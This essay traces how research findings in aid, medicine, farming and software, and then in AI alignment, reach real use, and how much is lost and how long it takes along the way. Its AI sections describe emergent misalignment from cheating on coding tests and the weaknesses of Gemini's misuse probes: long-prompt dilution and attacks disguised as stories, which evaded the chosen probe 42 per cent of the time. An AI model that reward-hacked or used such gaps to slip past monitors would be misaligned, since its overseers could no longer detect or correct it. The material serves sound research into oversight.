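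Unplanned routes can change which project looks best. Suppose a basic research project has a 3.4 per cent chance of success by its planned route and an independent 5 per cent chance by some route nobody has foreseen. Its total chance of success is 8.2 per cent. An applied project with corresponding chances of 6 and 1 per cent has a total of 6.9 per cent, so it looks better on planned routes alone but worse overall. But an enthusiast can set the 5 per cent figure at whatever level makes the basic project look worthwhile. A fair comparison needs an allowance for the applied project too, and a reason for giving the basic one a larger allowance.

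The examples of Newton and Darwin don't provide that number, because people remember them for work that mattered, and a list of great discoveries leaves out the curious people whose work led nowhere. One commenter replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that safety researchers now worry about, so unplanned routes can also lead to harm.

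Sparse autoencoders are a small, recent example of a partly unplanned benefit. The DeepMind team adopted them as a possible way to make any activation readable, but they performed worse than the team had hoped on several practical tests. They have still helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or place.

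The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. They expect too many researchers to choose such work anyway because it is the most enjoyable, so they would move the next researcher towards practical tasks. They suggest that people who do follow their curiosity explore freely for about two weeks before looking for a task on which the new insight helps. The task can be one that nobody had in mind at the start. If a genuine search finds no such task, the team considers that a bad sign for the project.

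## Losses and delays measured outside AI

The deception detector's link probabilities are guesses. In foreign aid and medicine, researchers have counted how many people or findings get through each stage of real chains. In agriculture and software, they have estimated how long the whole chain takes. A planner could use these figures as base rates, but only after checking how the researchers defined each stage, because small changes in definition can change the figures a lot.

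### The funnel of attrition

Howard White, an economist who evaluates development programmes, calls the loss of people along a programme's causal chain the "funnel of attrition". In *Theory-based systematic reviews* (2018), he uses it to explain why effects shrink towards the end of a chain and why fewer people take part than planners expect.

*Using the causal chain to make sense of the numbers*, by 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, sets out seven stages at which a project can lose people from its target population. People have to hear about the project, turn up, understand what they are supposed to do, agree with it and do it. Their actions then have to produce the intended result, and the result has to benefit them. If a project targeted 100 people and 80 per cent of those remaining got through each stage, 21 would benefit.

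In real funnels, losses vary more from stage to stage. A social fund pays for small public works, such as a school or a borehole, that a community proposes and helps to build. In *Community Participation in Social Funds in Malawi and Zambia*, Vajja and White (2006) surveyed about 500 people in each country, in communities that had received money from a social fund.

| Stage | Zambia | Share of previous stage | Malawi | Share of previous stage |
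|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the fund | 47% | 47% | 98% | 98% |
| Knew of the meeting to choose a project | 33% | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| Attended it | 23% | 70% | 58% | 73% |
| Spoke at it | 14% | 61% | 16% | 28% |

An intensive publicity campaign in Malawi had reached almost everybody, and two and a half times as many people attended the meeting there as in Zambia, but nearly the same share spoke. The steepest drop came at the first stage in Zambia and at the last in Malawi, so more publicity might have helped in Zambia but could have done almost nothing in Malawi.

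The interviews suggest that the last stage went wrong because a headmaster, a nurse or a village headman had usually picked the project before residents met. In Malawi, people came to the meeting to learn how many bricks they had to make. Vajja and White use the term "hippy model" for the official picture, in which residents meet as equals and agree on a project.

3ie thinks that with such a steep funnel, it is unsurprising that the evaluation found no effect on "social capital", meaning trust and cooperation among residents. That is reasonable, but one in six adults speaking at a public meeting isn't obviously a low figure. People can also skip stages in the table. A group of Zambian men who had worked on the fund's project told interviewers that they had never heard of the fund.

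The same communities had little drop-off for a different outcome, building the schools. When Vajja and White asked households whether they had given money, materials or labour, 83 per cent in Zambia and 91 per cent in Malawi said yes, and the schools were built. The project matched the top priority of only about one resident in seven, but most said they wouldn't have chosen anything else. In one Malawian district the problem came later, when children couldn't reach their new school in the rainy season because the bridges were in poor condition.

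An average can also hide where a chain breaks. 3ie describes a survey of 12 Indian villages in which about half of the respondents had voted for their village committee. Only six of the villages had held an election, and nearly everyone in those six had voted. The researchers were running regressions to find out what kind of person failed to vote, but the link probability of 0.5 mostly reflected whether a village had held an election.

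### What dilution does to sample size

Losses at each step between a programme and its intended outcome make its effect smaller and harder to detect. *Statistical Power and the Funnel of Attribution*, a World Bank post by the economist David McKenzie, illustrates this with invented figures for a course that prepares firms to seek investment.

| Stage | Of 1,000 untrained firms | Of 1,000 trained firms |
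|---|---|---|
| Want outside investment | 250 | 500 |
| Try to pitch to investors | 150 | 300 |
| Get to pitch | 50 | 100 |
| Receive investment | 10 | 20 |

The course doubles the number of firms at every stage. An evaluator needs 85 firms in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting its effect on the first stage, and 3,300 for the same chance at the last stage. With 1,000 firms in each group, the evaluator would miss a doubling of investment 62 per cent of the time. McKenzie's actual study covered five countries and had 346 firms in total.

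The loss is just as severe when few people take part in the first place. If a fraction p of a group takes up a programme that changes the outcome by d for each participant, the average change across the group is p × d. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect one tenth as large takes 100 times as many people. In general, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/p².

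An earlier World Bank post applies this to a course that should raise profits by 10 per cent, among firms whose profits average $1,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000. If every firm in the treated group attends, the experiment needs about 2,100 firms per group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the gain. If one in ten attends, it needs about 210,000 per group. McKenzie once worked on a financial education experiment in which 0.8 per cent took part, a rate that makes the required sample over 15,000 times larger than full participation would.

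The rule can be too pessimistic. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, McKenzie gives the example of a study that would have a 99.7 per cent chance of detecting an effect if everybody took part. With half taking part, the chance falls to 64.7 per cent if attendance is unrelated to benefit, but only to 90.4 per cent if the people who attend are exactly those who gain most. The rule can also be too optimistic if those who would gain most stay away. For example, a badly managed firm may not sign up for a management course because it doesn't know it needs one.

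One remedy is to start further along the funnel, for instance with firms already preparing a pitch. Another is to measure the effect on an early stage and multiply it by known rates for the later stages, but those rates must hold for the firms the course influenced. Firms that became interested only because of the course may be less serious than firms that were interested anyway. If so, a smaller share of them will go on to pitch, and the estimate will overstate the benefit.

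### One hundred and one promising findings

In medicine, researchers have tracked findings, rather than people, from basic science to clinical use. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) identified 101 articles, published from 1979 to 1983 in six major basic science journals, that clearly claimed a technology promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked what had become of each claim by October 2002. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* restates the results and adds the number of technologies in wide use.

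| Stage | Findings | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a clinical promise | 101 | |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 70% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 26% |
| In wide clinical use | 1 | 20% |

Of the 100 findings that fell short of wide use, 74 dropped out before anyone published a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. The last stage has the lowest pass rate, at one in five, but with only five cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. The 1 per cent rate for the whole chain is also uncertain, and the true rate could be as high as 5 per cent.

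Of the 27 findings that were tested, 19 had at least one favourable trial. That is a lenient standard, because a finding with one good result and several bad ones would meet it. Even so, a planner who considered only whether a finding would work in a trial would have missed most of the risk.

A longer follow-up would probably not have changed the results much, because a technology that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to do so afterwards. The strongest predictor of testing was a link to industry. When one of the original authors worked for a company, trials came about eight times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies may speed up research, or they may pick findings that were already heading for trials, and this comparison can't separate the two.

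A newer count, by Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), starts later, at animal testing. Their paper, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, combined 122 reviews of treatments for 54 conditions. Among the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, 50 per cent had reached a human study, 40 per cent a randomised trial, and 5 per cent regulatory approval. So four in five of the treatments that reached a human study went on to a randomised trial, but only one in eight of those gained approval. Concordance between positive findings in animals and people was 86 per cent. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that both the animal studies and the early trials were poorly designed.

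Their data also show that the links do not always come in the order a diagram suggests. For 31 per cent of the treatments that people had tried, the first recorded animal experiment came after the first clinical study.

The success rate depends even more on the definition of success than on where the count begins. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* covers treatments for acute injury that researchers first tried in rodents. Of the 83 drugs that reached human trials, three won approval as new drugs for the injury, four more succeeded with caveats, and another 29 had approval for some other condition. The success rate is 4 per cent counting only the first group, 8 per cent with the second added, and 43 per cent with all three. The highest figure isn't evidence of unplanned benefits, though, because the 29 include drugs such as statins, which doctors already prescribed for cholesterol.

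### Drugs in clinical trials

Drug companies keep detailed records of the later stages of this chain. Phase I trials check safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II gives the first real indication of whether the drug works in patients, and Phase III tests it on a larger number. The company then applies for approval. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* summarises an industry analysis of 7,455 development programmes between 2006 and 2015. The analysis multiplied the success rates of these four steps and found that a drug entering Phase I had a 9.6 per cent chance of approval.

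In an analysis by the trade association BIO and two partners, the success rate for drugs was 63.2 per cent in Phase I, 30.7 per cent in Phase II, 58.1 per cent in Phase III and 85.3 per cent for the application for approval. Phase II had the lowest rate, but even a drug that was certain to pass it would have had only a 31 per cent chance of approval overall. For psychiatric drugs, the Phase II rate was 24 per cent and the overall chance of approval was 6.2 per cent.

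The rates can be multiplied because each covers only drugs that had passed the earlier phases. But the drugs in Phase III in 2010 were not the ones in Phase I that year, so the product describes a hypothetical drug that faces the decade's average conditions at every phase. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warn in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from industry-curated databases, which may favour some kinds of drug over others.

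The rate has changed little since. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a composite success rate of 10.8 per cent for 2023, the highest since 2018. IQVIA (2026) reports that success rates are holding steady while development times have lengthened to match the longest of the past decade. It also reports that programmes at small companies that use AI passed Phase I 75 per cent of the time in the latest three-year window. Phase I was never the main obstacle, though, and on the figures for 2006 to 2015 a guaranteed pass there would raise the chance of approval only from 9.6 to 15 per cent.

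The animal and clinical figures roughly agree. If half of animal-tested treatments go on to human trials and 9.6 per cent of those are approved, 4.8 per cent should be approved overall, and Ineichen and colleagues found 5 per cent. The agreement is partly luck, because the treatments they counted include surgery and diets as well as drugs.

Losses also occur after approval. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011, and only 49 per cent ever appeared in a ranking of the 3,000 best sellers. Sales are a crude measure of benefit, because a drug for a rare disease can help its patients greatly and sell very little.

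### Where the seventeen years come from

Writers on medical research often say that it takes 17 years to reach practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that few of them measured the same thing.

| Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of clinical testing | Marketing approval | 7.5 |
| Publication | British clinical guideline | 8 (median; range 0 to 49) |
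| Original research | Use in practice | 17 |
| First description | Highly cited publication | 24 (median) |
| Research that made a drug possible | Drug on the market | 28 (mean; range 11 to 67) |

Three sources arrived at a lag of 17 years using different methods. One added up lags from studies of individual stages. Another traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of citations and got between 13 and 21 years. The third gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it. Morris and colleagues wonder whether the figures agree only because citation indexes and memories don't go back far enough to reveal much longer lags.

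One component of the sum was a range of 6 to 13 years, so the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years. The averages for different stages also describe different treatments, and those that complete every stage may be unusually quick. Medians can't simply be added either. If half of all treatments take one year to complete a stage and half take nine, two such stages take ten years on average, but a quarter of treatments will need only two years and another quarter will need 18.

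Morris and colleagues mention that evidence for giving clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack took six years to produce a standard recommendation. Practice also sometimes gets ahead of research, as when doctors gave heart patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years without any evidence that it worked.

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take*, tried to measure every case between the same two points. The first is when someone defines a treatment clearly enough to select it for testing, and the second is when a national effort to introduce it begins in Britain. Two drugs took 20 and 23 years, and screening for a dangerous swelling of the main artery took 26. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, took 49 years for depression and 48 for schizophrenia.

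These lags are longer than 17 years because they cover more of the chain, and the choice of end point can still double the measured lag. Hanney and colleagues count 26 years from the first evidence that smoking causes illness to a ban on television advertising, and 54 years to a widespread advertising ban. The step from the first policy statement to use took no time for both drugs but ten years for the talking treatment for depression, perhaps because a health service can buy a pill at once but has to train therapists.

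Such figures often include only the successes. Ineichen and colleagues report a median of ten years from first animal study to approval among treatments that were approved. They could not calculate a median for all treatments, because fewer than half reached even a human study. A funder who uses the ten-year figure to estimate how long a new project will take is assuming that the project will succeed.

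The financial return on research depends on the length of the lag. For British research on heart disease, the health benefits alone gave an annual return of 9 per cent with a lag of 17 years. The return would be 13 per cent with a lag of 10 years and 6 per cent with a lag of 25 years.

Lags can shrink in an emergency. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined early in the pandemic why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. The first vaccines reached the public within a year of the virus's genome being published. The length of the lag again depends on the starting point, because the messenger RNA research behind two of those vaccines went back decades.

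### Farms and software

Agricultural economists usually relate farm productivity in one year to a weighted sum of research spending in earlier years, rather than following individual findings. The weights show how long a year's spending takes to have its effect. For American agriculture, Julian Alston, Philip Pardey and colleagues estimated in *Persistence Pays* (2010) that the effect peaks about 24 years after the spending and lasts for about 50. In another widely used model, by Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson, the effect starts after two years, builds for seven, stays level for six and fades over the next twenty, ending 35 years after the spending.

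In both models, the economist has to choose the general shape of the weights in advance. Research spending and farm output have each risen fairly smoothly for decades, so different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. The lag is long and the returns are high in all the studies, but their results don't show how many projects failed, because the spending totals combine failed projects with successful ones.

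The standard estimate for software comes from Samuel Redwine and William Riddle, who in 1985 traced the history of a set of technologies including structured programming and the Unix operating system. They concluded that a technology generally takes 15 to 20 years to go from first conception to the point where most professionals know how to use it. In 2006 Mary Shaw and Paul Clements applied Redwine and Riddle's stages to the study of software architecture, the large-scale organisation of programs, and described a similar progression over nearly two decades. This adds only one case, and Shaw and Clements had helped to found the field they were assessing. Redwine and Riddle's technologies had all become well known enough to study, so their estimate covers how long successful technologies take but not how many technologies succeed.

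| What moves along the chain | Share that gets through | Lag | Stage with the lowest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambian residents | 14% spoke at the meeting | Not measured | Hearing of the fund |
| Malawian residents | 16% spoke at the meeting | Not measured | Speaking |
| Promising basic findings | 5% licensed and 1% in wide use after about 20 years | Not measured | Wide use, from only five cases |
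| Animal-tested treatments | 5% approved | 10 years, successes only | Approval after a randomised trial |
| Drugs entering Phase I | 9.6% approved | About 7.5 years | Phase II |
| Spending on farm research | Not counted | About 24 years to the peak | Unknown |
| Software technologies | Not counted | 15 to 20 years | Unknown |

No field in the table has good figures for both survival and delay from the first result to the final benefit. The medical chains suggest that a plausibly useful finding has roughly a one in twenty chance of becoming an approved product. They don't support a general rule about which link is weakest, because that depends on the starting point and on how finely the researchers divided the stages.

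### What carries over to AI research

The early loss in medicine probably has a counterpart in AI. Three-quarters of the promising findings never had a published trial, and biology and regulation do not explain all of that loss. Somebody has to notice a result, believe it and pay to test it further, whether the result concerns a new molecule or a way to detect deception. The step from mice to patients also resembles the step from small models to frontier models, but the resemblance does not justify applying the 50 per cent figure to AI.

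Drug companies need approval to sell a drug, but AI developers generally don't need approval to change how they train a model. This should make adoption faster, but approval also screens out treatments that don't work. Without a similar check, more methods may come into use and a smaller share of them may be effective, as with lidocaine.

Trials are also faster in AI research than in medicine. A medical trial has to recruit patients and wait for them to recover or fall ill, while an AI researcher can run thousands of test conversations in a day. Even that many can be too few when the harm is rare, because irrelevant conversations dilute the measured effect. If a safeguard makes a difference in one conversation in 10,000, measuring its average effect over all conversations takes 100 million times the sample that would be enough if every conversation were relevant. The researcher can avoid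 this by testing only on staged cases of deception, which follows McKenzie's advice to begin further along the funnel, but such a test doesn't show how often these cases arise in ordinary use.

The number of adopters may matter most. Thousands of farmers and doctors adopt new methods one by one, so a new crop or treatment spreads gradually. If each of 1,000 clinics independently has a 0.4 chance of adopting a treatment, between 370 and 430 will almost always adopt it. Only a few companies build frontier models. If one of them served every user and had the same 0.4 chance of adopting the detector, average coverage would still be 40 per cent, but the detector would cover either everyone or no one. Having few adopters also makes the base rate hard to estimate. If two of five developers adopted a method, the true rate for developers like them could be anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent.

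## How long alignment results have taken to reach deployed systems

Nobody seems to have measured what share of alignment methods developers adopt, or how long adoption usually takes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, but it examines the papers' topics, not what became of their methods. It also notes that companies that build products on a developer's model have to add many safeguards themselves, and that little or no published research examines how widely they do so.

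The table gives dates for eight methods, taken from papers, announcements and the documents that developers release with their models. The sample is small, and most of the methods are included because a developer announced using them, so the dates can illustrate how delays arise but can't be used to estimate how often research succeeds.

| Method | First idea | First shown on language models | First confirmed production use | Steps in between | Did the authors work for the adopter? |
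|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback: training on people's choices between outputs | June 2017 | September 2019 | November 2022, OpenAI | Summarising text, following instructions | Some in 2017, most later |
| Constitutional AI: training on an AI's judgements, guided by written principles | December 2022 | December 2022 | March 2023, Anthropic | None published | Yes |
| Deliberative alignment: teaching a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers | December 2024 | December 2024 | December 2024, OpenAI | None published | Yes |
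| Constitutional classifiers: separate models that screen prompts and answers | January 2025 | January 2025 | May 2025, Anthropic | A public challenge to break them | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting: telling a model in training that a bad behaviour is allowed, so that it does not generalise | February 2025, in a related experiment | October 2025 | By November 2025, Anthropic | None published | Some |
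| Activation probes: small classifiers that read a model's activations | October 2016 | 2023, as a safety tool | By January 2026, Google | Detecting deception and misuse, handling long prompts | Not in 2016, but yes in 2026 |
| Debate: two AI systems argue and a person judges | May 2018 | By 2024 | None documented | Small experiments | Not applicable |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits up a hard task among AI assistants, and a model learns from the combined answer | October 2018 | 2021, in a related form | None documented | Summarising books | Not applicable |

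### From robots and video games to ChatGPT

Learning from human feedback has the best-documented history of the eight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour, rather than giving them a score to maximise. The method worked for Atari games and simulated robots, with feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. Teaching an agent a complex new behaviour took about an hour of a person's time.

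OpenAI applied the idea to language models in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to do what users ask, had become the default for programmers who paid to use the company's models. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. According to the announcement, this was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product.

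Even here, adoption is hard to date. Customers had been using an earlier version since January 2021. According to a footnote in the announcement, the models on sale used a "slightly different training method" from the one the announcement described. OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained them by supervised learning on answers written by people and on model outputs that contractors had given the top score. This training did not include reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method central to the 2017 paper. The first model that OpenAI listed as using the full method, text-davinci-003, came out in November 2022, the same week as ChatGPT.

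| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper | Early version on sale, January 2021 | 3 years 7 months |
| 2017 paper | InstructGPT becomes the default, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| 2017 paper | Full method on sale, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| First use on language models, September 2019 | Full method on sale, November 2022 | 3 years 2 months |
| InstructGPT paper, March 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the default, January 2022 | Minus 2 months |

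The last row is negative because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) appeared after the models were in use.

Some of the researchers behind the method worked on it through to deployment. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, listed first and second on the 2017 paper, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper five years later. Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI by then, and he co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. A planner who assumed that people unconnected to the research would decide whether to adopt it would have misjudged this step.

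The method also made the product better. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, and the extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data of the original training. The extra training made the model worse at some academic tasks. OpenAI wrote that developers are less likely to adopt techniques with such side effects, and it largely removed this one by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. A safeguard that has drawbacks and doesn't improve the product might take much longer to be deployed, or never be deployed.

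Some critics think the commercial appeal explains nearly everything. *What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that a person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done almost the same work. It also reports that ChatGPT took much of its code from WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet. One member of the team called ChatGPT "WebGPT minus the Web". Some of WebGPT's staff saw the project as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest.

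Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations. The essay rejects this, citing the contractors' strong preference for InstructGPT. OpenAI sold supervised models for most of 2022, so such a product was clearly possible, but it is much harder to know whether it would have been as popular.

### Methods that never left the company

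Four of the methods in the table took less than a year from first publication to use. In each case a developer was working on its own models.

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022, launched its chatbot Claude in March 2023, and explained in May that it had trained Claude this way. The lag from publication to launch was three months, but the method reuses the reinforcement learning developed for human feedback and replaces many of the human judgements with an AI's. Counted from the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback, the lag is five years and nine months. Anthropic also worked on Constitutional AI for an unknown period before publishing the paper.

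OpenAI published deliberative alignment about two weeks after releasing o1, whose documentation already named the method. Anthropic followed the more familiar order of publishing before deploying with constitutional classifiers. It described them in January 2025, invited the public to try to defeat them in February, and deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May.

Inoculation prompting is harder to date. A model that learns to cheat on coding tests during training may start to behave badly in situations unrelated to code, a pattern known as emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting makes this spread less likely by saying in the training prompt that cheating is allowed on these tests. The first study of emergent misalignment, in February 2025, already included a similar result. Models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, but they seemed fine if the user in the training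 examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Two papers on the method itself followed in October.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training, citing a paper that Anthropic researchers published in November 2025. That paper came out a month after the October papers, so the company may well have been using the method before either of them appeared. Some of the testing came after adoption, including small experiments in *Conditional misalignment*, which found that the method could leave bad behaviour that reappeared when a prompt resembled the ones used in training.

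The useful figure for an outside researcher is the time from publication to adoption, while for a company's own staff it is the time from the first internal experiment to release. Companies rarely publish the date of that experiment. The three months for Constitutional AI are therefore a poor estimate of either figure.

### How probes reached Gemini

Activation probes are the closest real counterpart to the deception detector. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what a neural network represents at each layer. If a simple classifier could predict something from a layer's activations, the layer contained that information in an easily readable form. Alain and Bengio were studying image recognition, not proposing a safety device.

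*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how later researchers turned probing into a monitoring method. Researchers adapted it to safety in 2023, and in 2025 several teams used probes to detect deceptive intent, high-stakes conversations and attempts at misuse. The main attraction of probes was that they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, because they use activations the model has already computed. Using a second language model to read every conversation can double that cost.

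The team at Google DeepMind wanted to catch people who were asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a set of activations for each one. The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

This works on short prompts but fails badly on long ones. Suppose the probe treats any positive average as an attack, and a malicious request has 90 tokens that each score +10. On its own, the request averages +10 and the probe flags it. But if the user pastes it in front of harmless code, so that the prompt has 900,000 tokens and all the others score −1, the average falls to about −0.999 and the probe misses the attack.

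One remedy could be to use the highest score instead of the average, but a long prompt would then have many more chances to set off a false alarm. If a prompt contains 90,000 separate stretches of ten tokens, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of looking malicious by accident, about 9 per cent of harmless prompts of that length will trigger the probe.

Both problems appeared in the tests.

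| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| One of the probes that take the highest score | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe with a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

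Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments. It computes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens in the prompt and keeps the highest. The short window prevents harmless text from drowning out a malicious request, and averaging over ten tokens makes a single odd token less likely to cause an alarm.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the memory of the team's chips. The new designs did about as well after training only on short prompts.

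The team then combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. The system allows prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the uncertain ones in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. Sending Flash about 8 per cent of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. In one comparison, the cascade outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

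In calculating the error rate, the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all users are harmless. A developer who worried more about attacks might rank the probes differently. None of the designs solved the problem of determined attackers. When the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them.

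Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They don't say which probe was deployed or when, but deployment must have begun by January 2026, when the paper appeared. All seven authors worked at Google DeepMind. They thank a separate group at Google that worked on putting probes into Gemini, naming 15 of its members. Judging by the names alone, getting the probes adopted involved at least as many people as the research.

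The lag depends almost entirely on the starting point. It is up to nine years and three months from Alain and Bengio's paper, and about two to three years from the first safety uses. The paper that solved the problem of long prompts came out at the same time as deployment or after it, so the lag from that paper is zero or less.

This is encouraging evidence for the deception detector, which is a similar tool. A probe has now passed the links for frontier models and adoption, and researchers repaired a failure that appeared under deployment conditions. But the Gemini probes look for harmful requests from users, and cybersecurity experts can write and label examples of those. Real examples of a model trying to deceive someone are much harder to collect, and a probe trained on staged examples may have learned to recognise the staging.

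### Two proposals still waiting

People can compare two summaries of a short article, but they may be unable to judge an answer that took an AI system a thousand steps to reach. Debate and iterated amplification, both proposed in 2018, address this problem. Debate would have a second system point out flaws in the answer, and amplification would break the question into pieces small enough for a person to check.

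Neither has a well-documented production use. *What just happened?* attributes this partly to the people behind the proposals moving on to engineering work on learning from human feedback, which it says had little connection with the theory. The essay is one participant's recollection, written to support an argument, so it doesn't establish everybody's motives. OpenAI did test a related idea in 2021, when it trained a model to summarise whole books by first summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries.

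By October 2026, debate had gone about eight years and five months without a documented adoption, and amplification eight years. These periods can't be counted as adoption lags because they haven't ended. Both methods could still succeed, and a developer may have used something similar without announcing it, but leaving them out would distort any estimate of how long adoption takes.

### Why successes alone give too short a lag

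The six adopted methods took approximately 0, 3, 4, 9, 65 and 111 months to go from first idea to production use, with a median of six and a half months. Debate and amplification have not yet reached production, so their times can only be given as at least 101 and at least 96 months. Including them changes the two middle values to 9 and 65 months, so the median could be anywhere from nine months to more than five years.

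The true median for alignment research as a whole must be longer, because most unused methods are obscure and don't appear in the table. If more than half of all methods never reach deployed systems, there is no median, because the middle method never arrives, as with the animal-tested treatments.

Statisticians call an unfinished case "censored". It gives a lower limit on the delay, and the right way to use it is to count it for as long as it was observed. The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, is another application of the chain rule.

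Suppose there are ten methods. Developers adopted two of them after one year and one after four years. The other seven are unused, and researchers published them 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 8 years ago. At the end of the first year, eight of the ten were still waiting, a share of 0.8. The next adoption came at four years. By then the three youngest methods have dropped out of the calculation, because nobody knows what they will look like at that age. Five methods remain, and one of them was adopted, so four fifths kept waiting. The chance of still being unused after four years is

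0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

and the estimated chance of adoption within four years is 36 per cent. Dividing three adoptions by ten methods would give 30 per cent, which is too low because it treats the youngest methods as if they had already failed. The median among the three successes, one year, would suggest that adoption is quick and normal.

The calculation assumes that the methods still waiting to be adopted have the same prospects as others of their age, which is wrong if researchers have given up on them. An abandoned method should stay in the count as never adopted. If researchers had abandoned the three youngest, the estimate would fall back to 30 per cent. Anyone tracking real methods would therefore need to record when work on each one stopped, as well as when it started.

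A similar bias can create a false trend. By October 2026, a method from December 2024 could have had a lag of at most 22 months, which may partly explain why lags in the table fall from years to months. Suppose that, in every year, half of new methods take one year to reach a product and half take nine. The methods from 2016 would have an average lag of five years, but those from 2024 would average one year because only the fast half would have reached a product. Lags may also have really become shorter, since developers now release models more often and employ more safety researchers, but the two effects can't be separated using this table alone.

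### Lag and the number of links

A long delay before deployment does not mean that many steps had to succeed. About seven years passed between the original paper on probes and their adaptation to safety, while the later steps, including detecting misuse, handling long prompts and going into production, took about three. Constitutional classifiers also had to work, carry over to a frontier model, withstand real attacks and win a developer's approval, yet they went from paper to product in under four months.

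One reason for shorter lags is that a company can take several steps at once. Suppose a method has four steps, each taking six months and each with an 80 per cent chance of success. An outside team that takes them in sequence needs two years. A developer that tests the method directly on the model it is about to release might finish all four together in six months. The developer gets the result sooner, but the chance that all four steps succeed is 41 per cent in both cases.

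Time affects the odds indirectly, because a method can become obsolete before it is deployed. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a change in how developers build models makes a method useless, the method has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 39 per cent chance of surviving nine. A slow chain needs a higher probability for "it stays in use as models change", or a method that depends less on the details of current models. Probes seem to have depended less on those details, since the basic idea of reading a network's activations carried over from image recognition to Gemini.

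### Staff research and outside research

In all six successful cases, staff of the developer that adopted the method did at least part of the research. Four of the methods came wholly or mainly from that developer. Academics in Montreal developed the first probes, but Google DeepMind developed the version for Gemini. Inoculation prompting has the most mixed origins. Daniel Tan, the first author of one of the October papers, is at University College London and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, while Anthropic staff helped write the other paper.

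Strauss and colleagues counted 795 safety and reliability papers from six American universities and 383 from five AI companies. If developers chose methods regardless of origin, about two thirds of the ones they adopted should come from the universities, but none of the six adopted methods clearly does.

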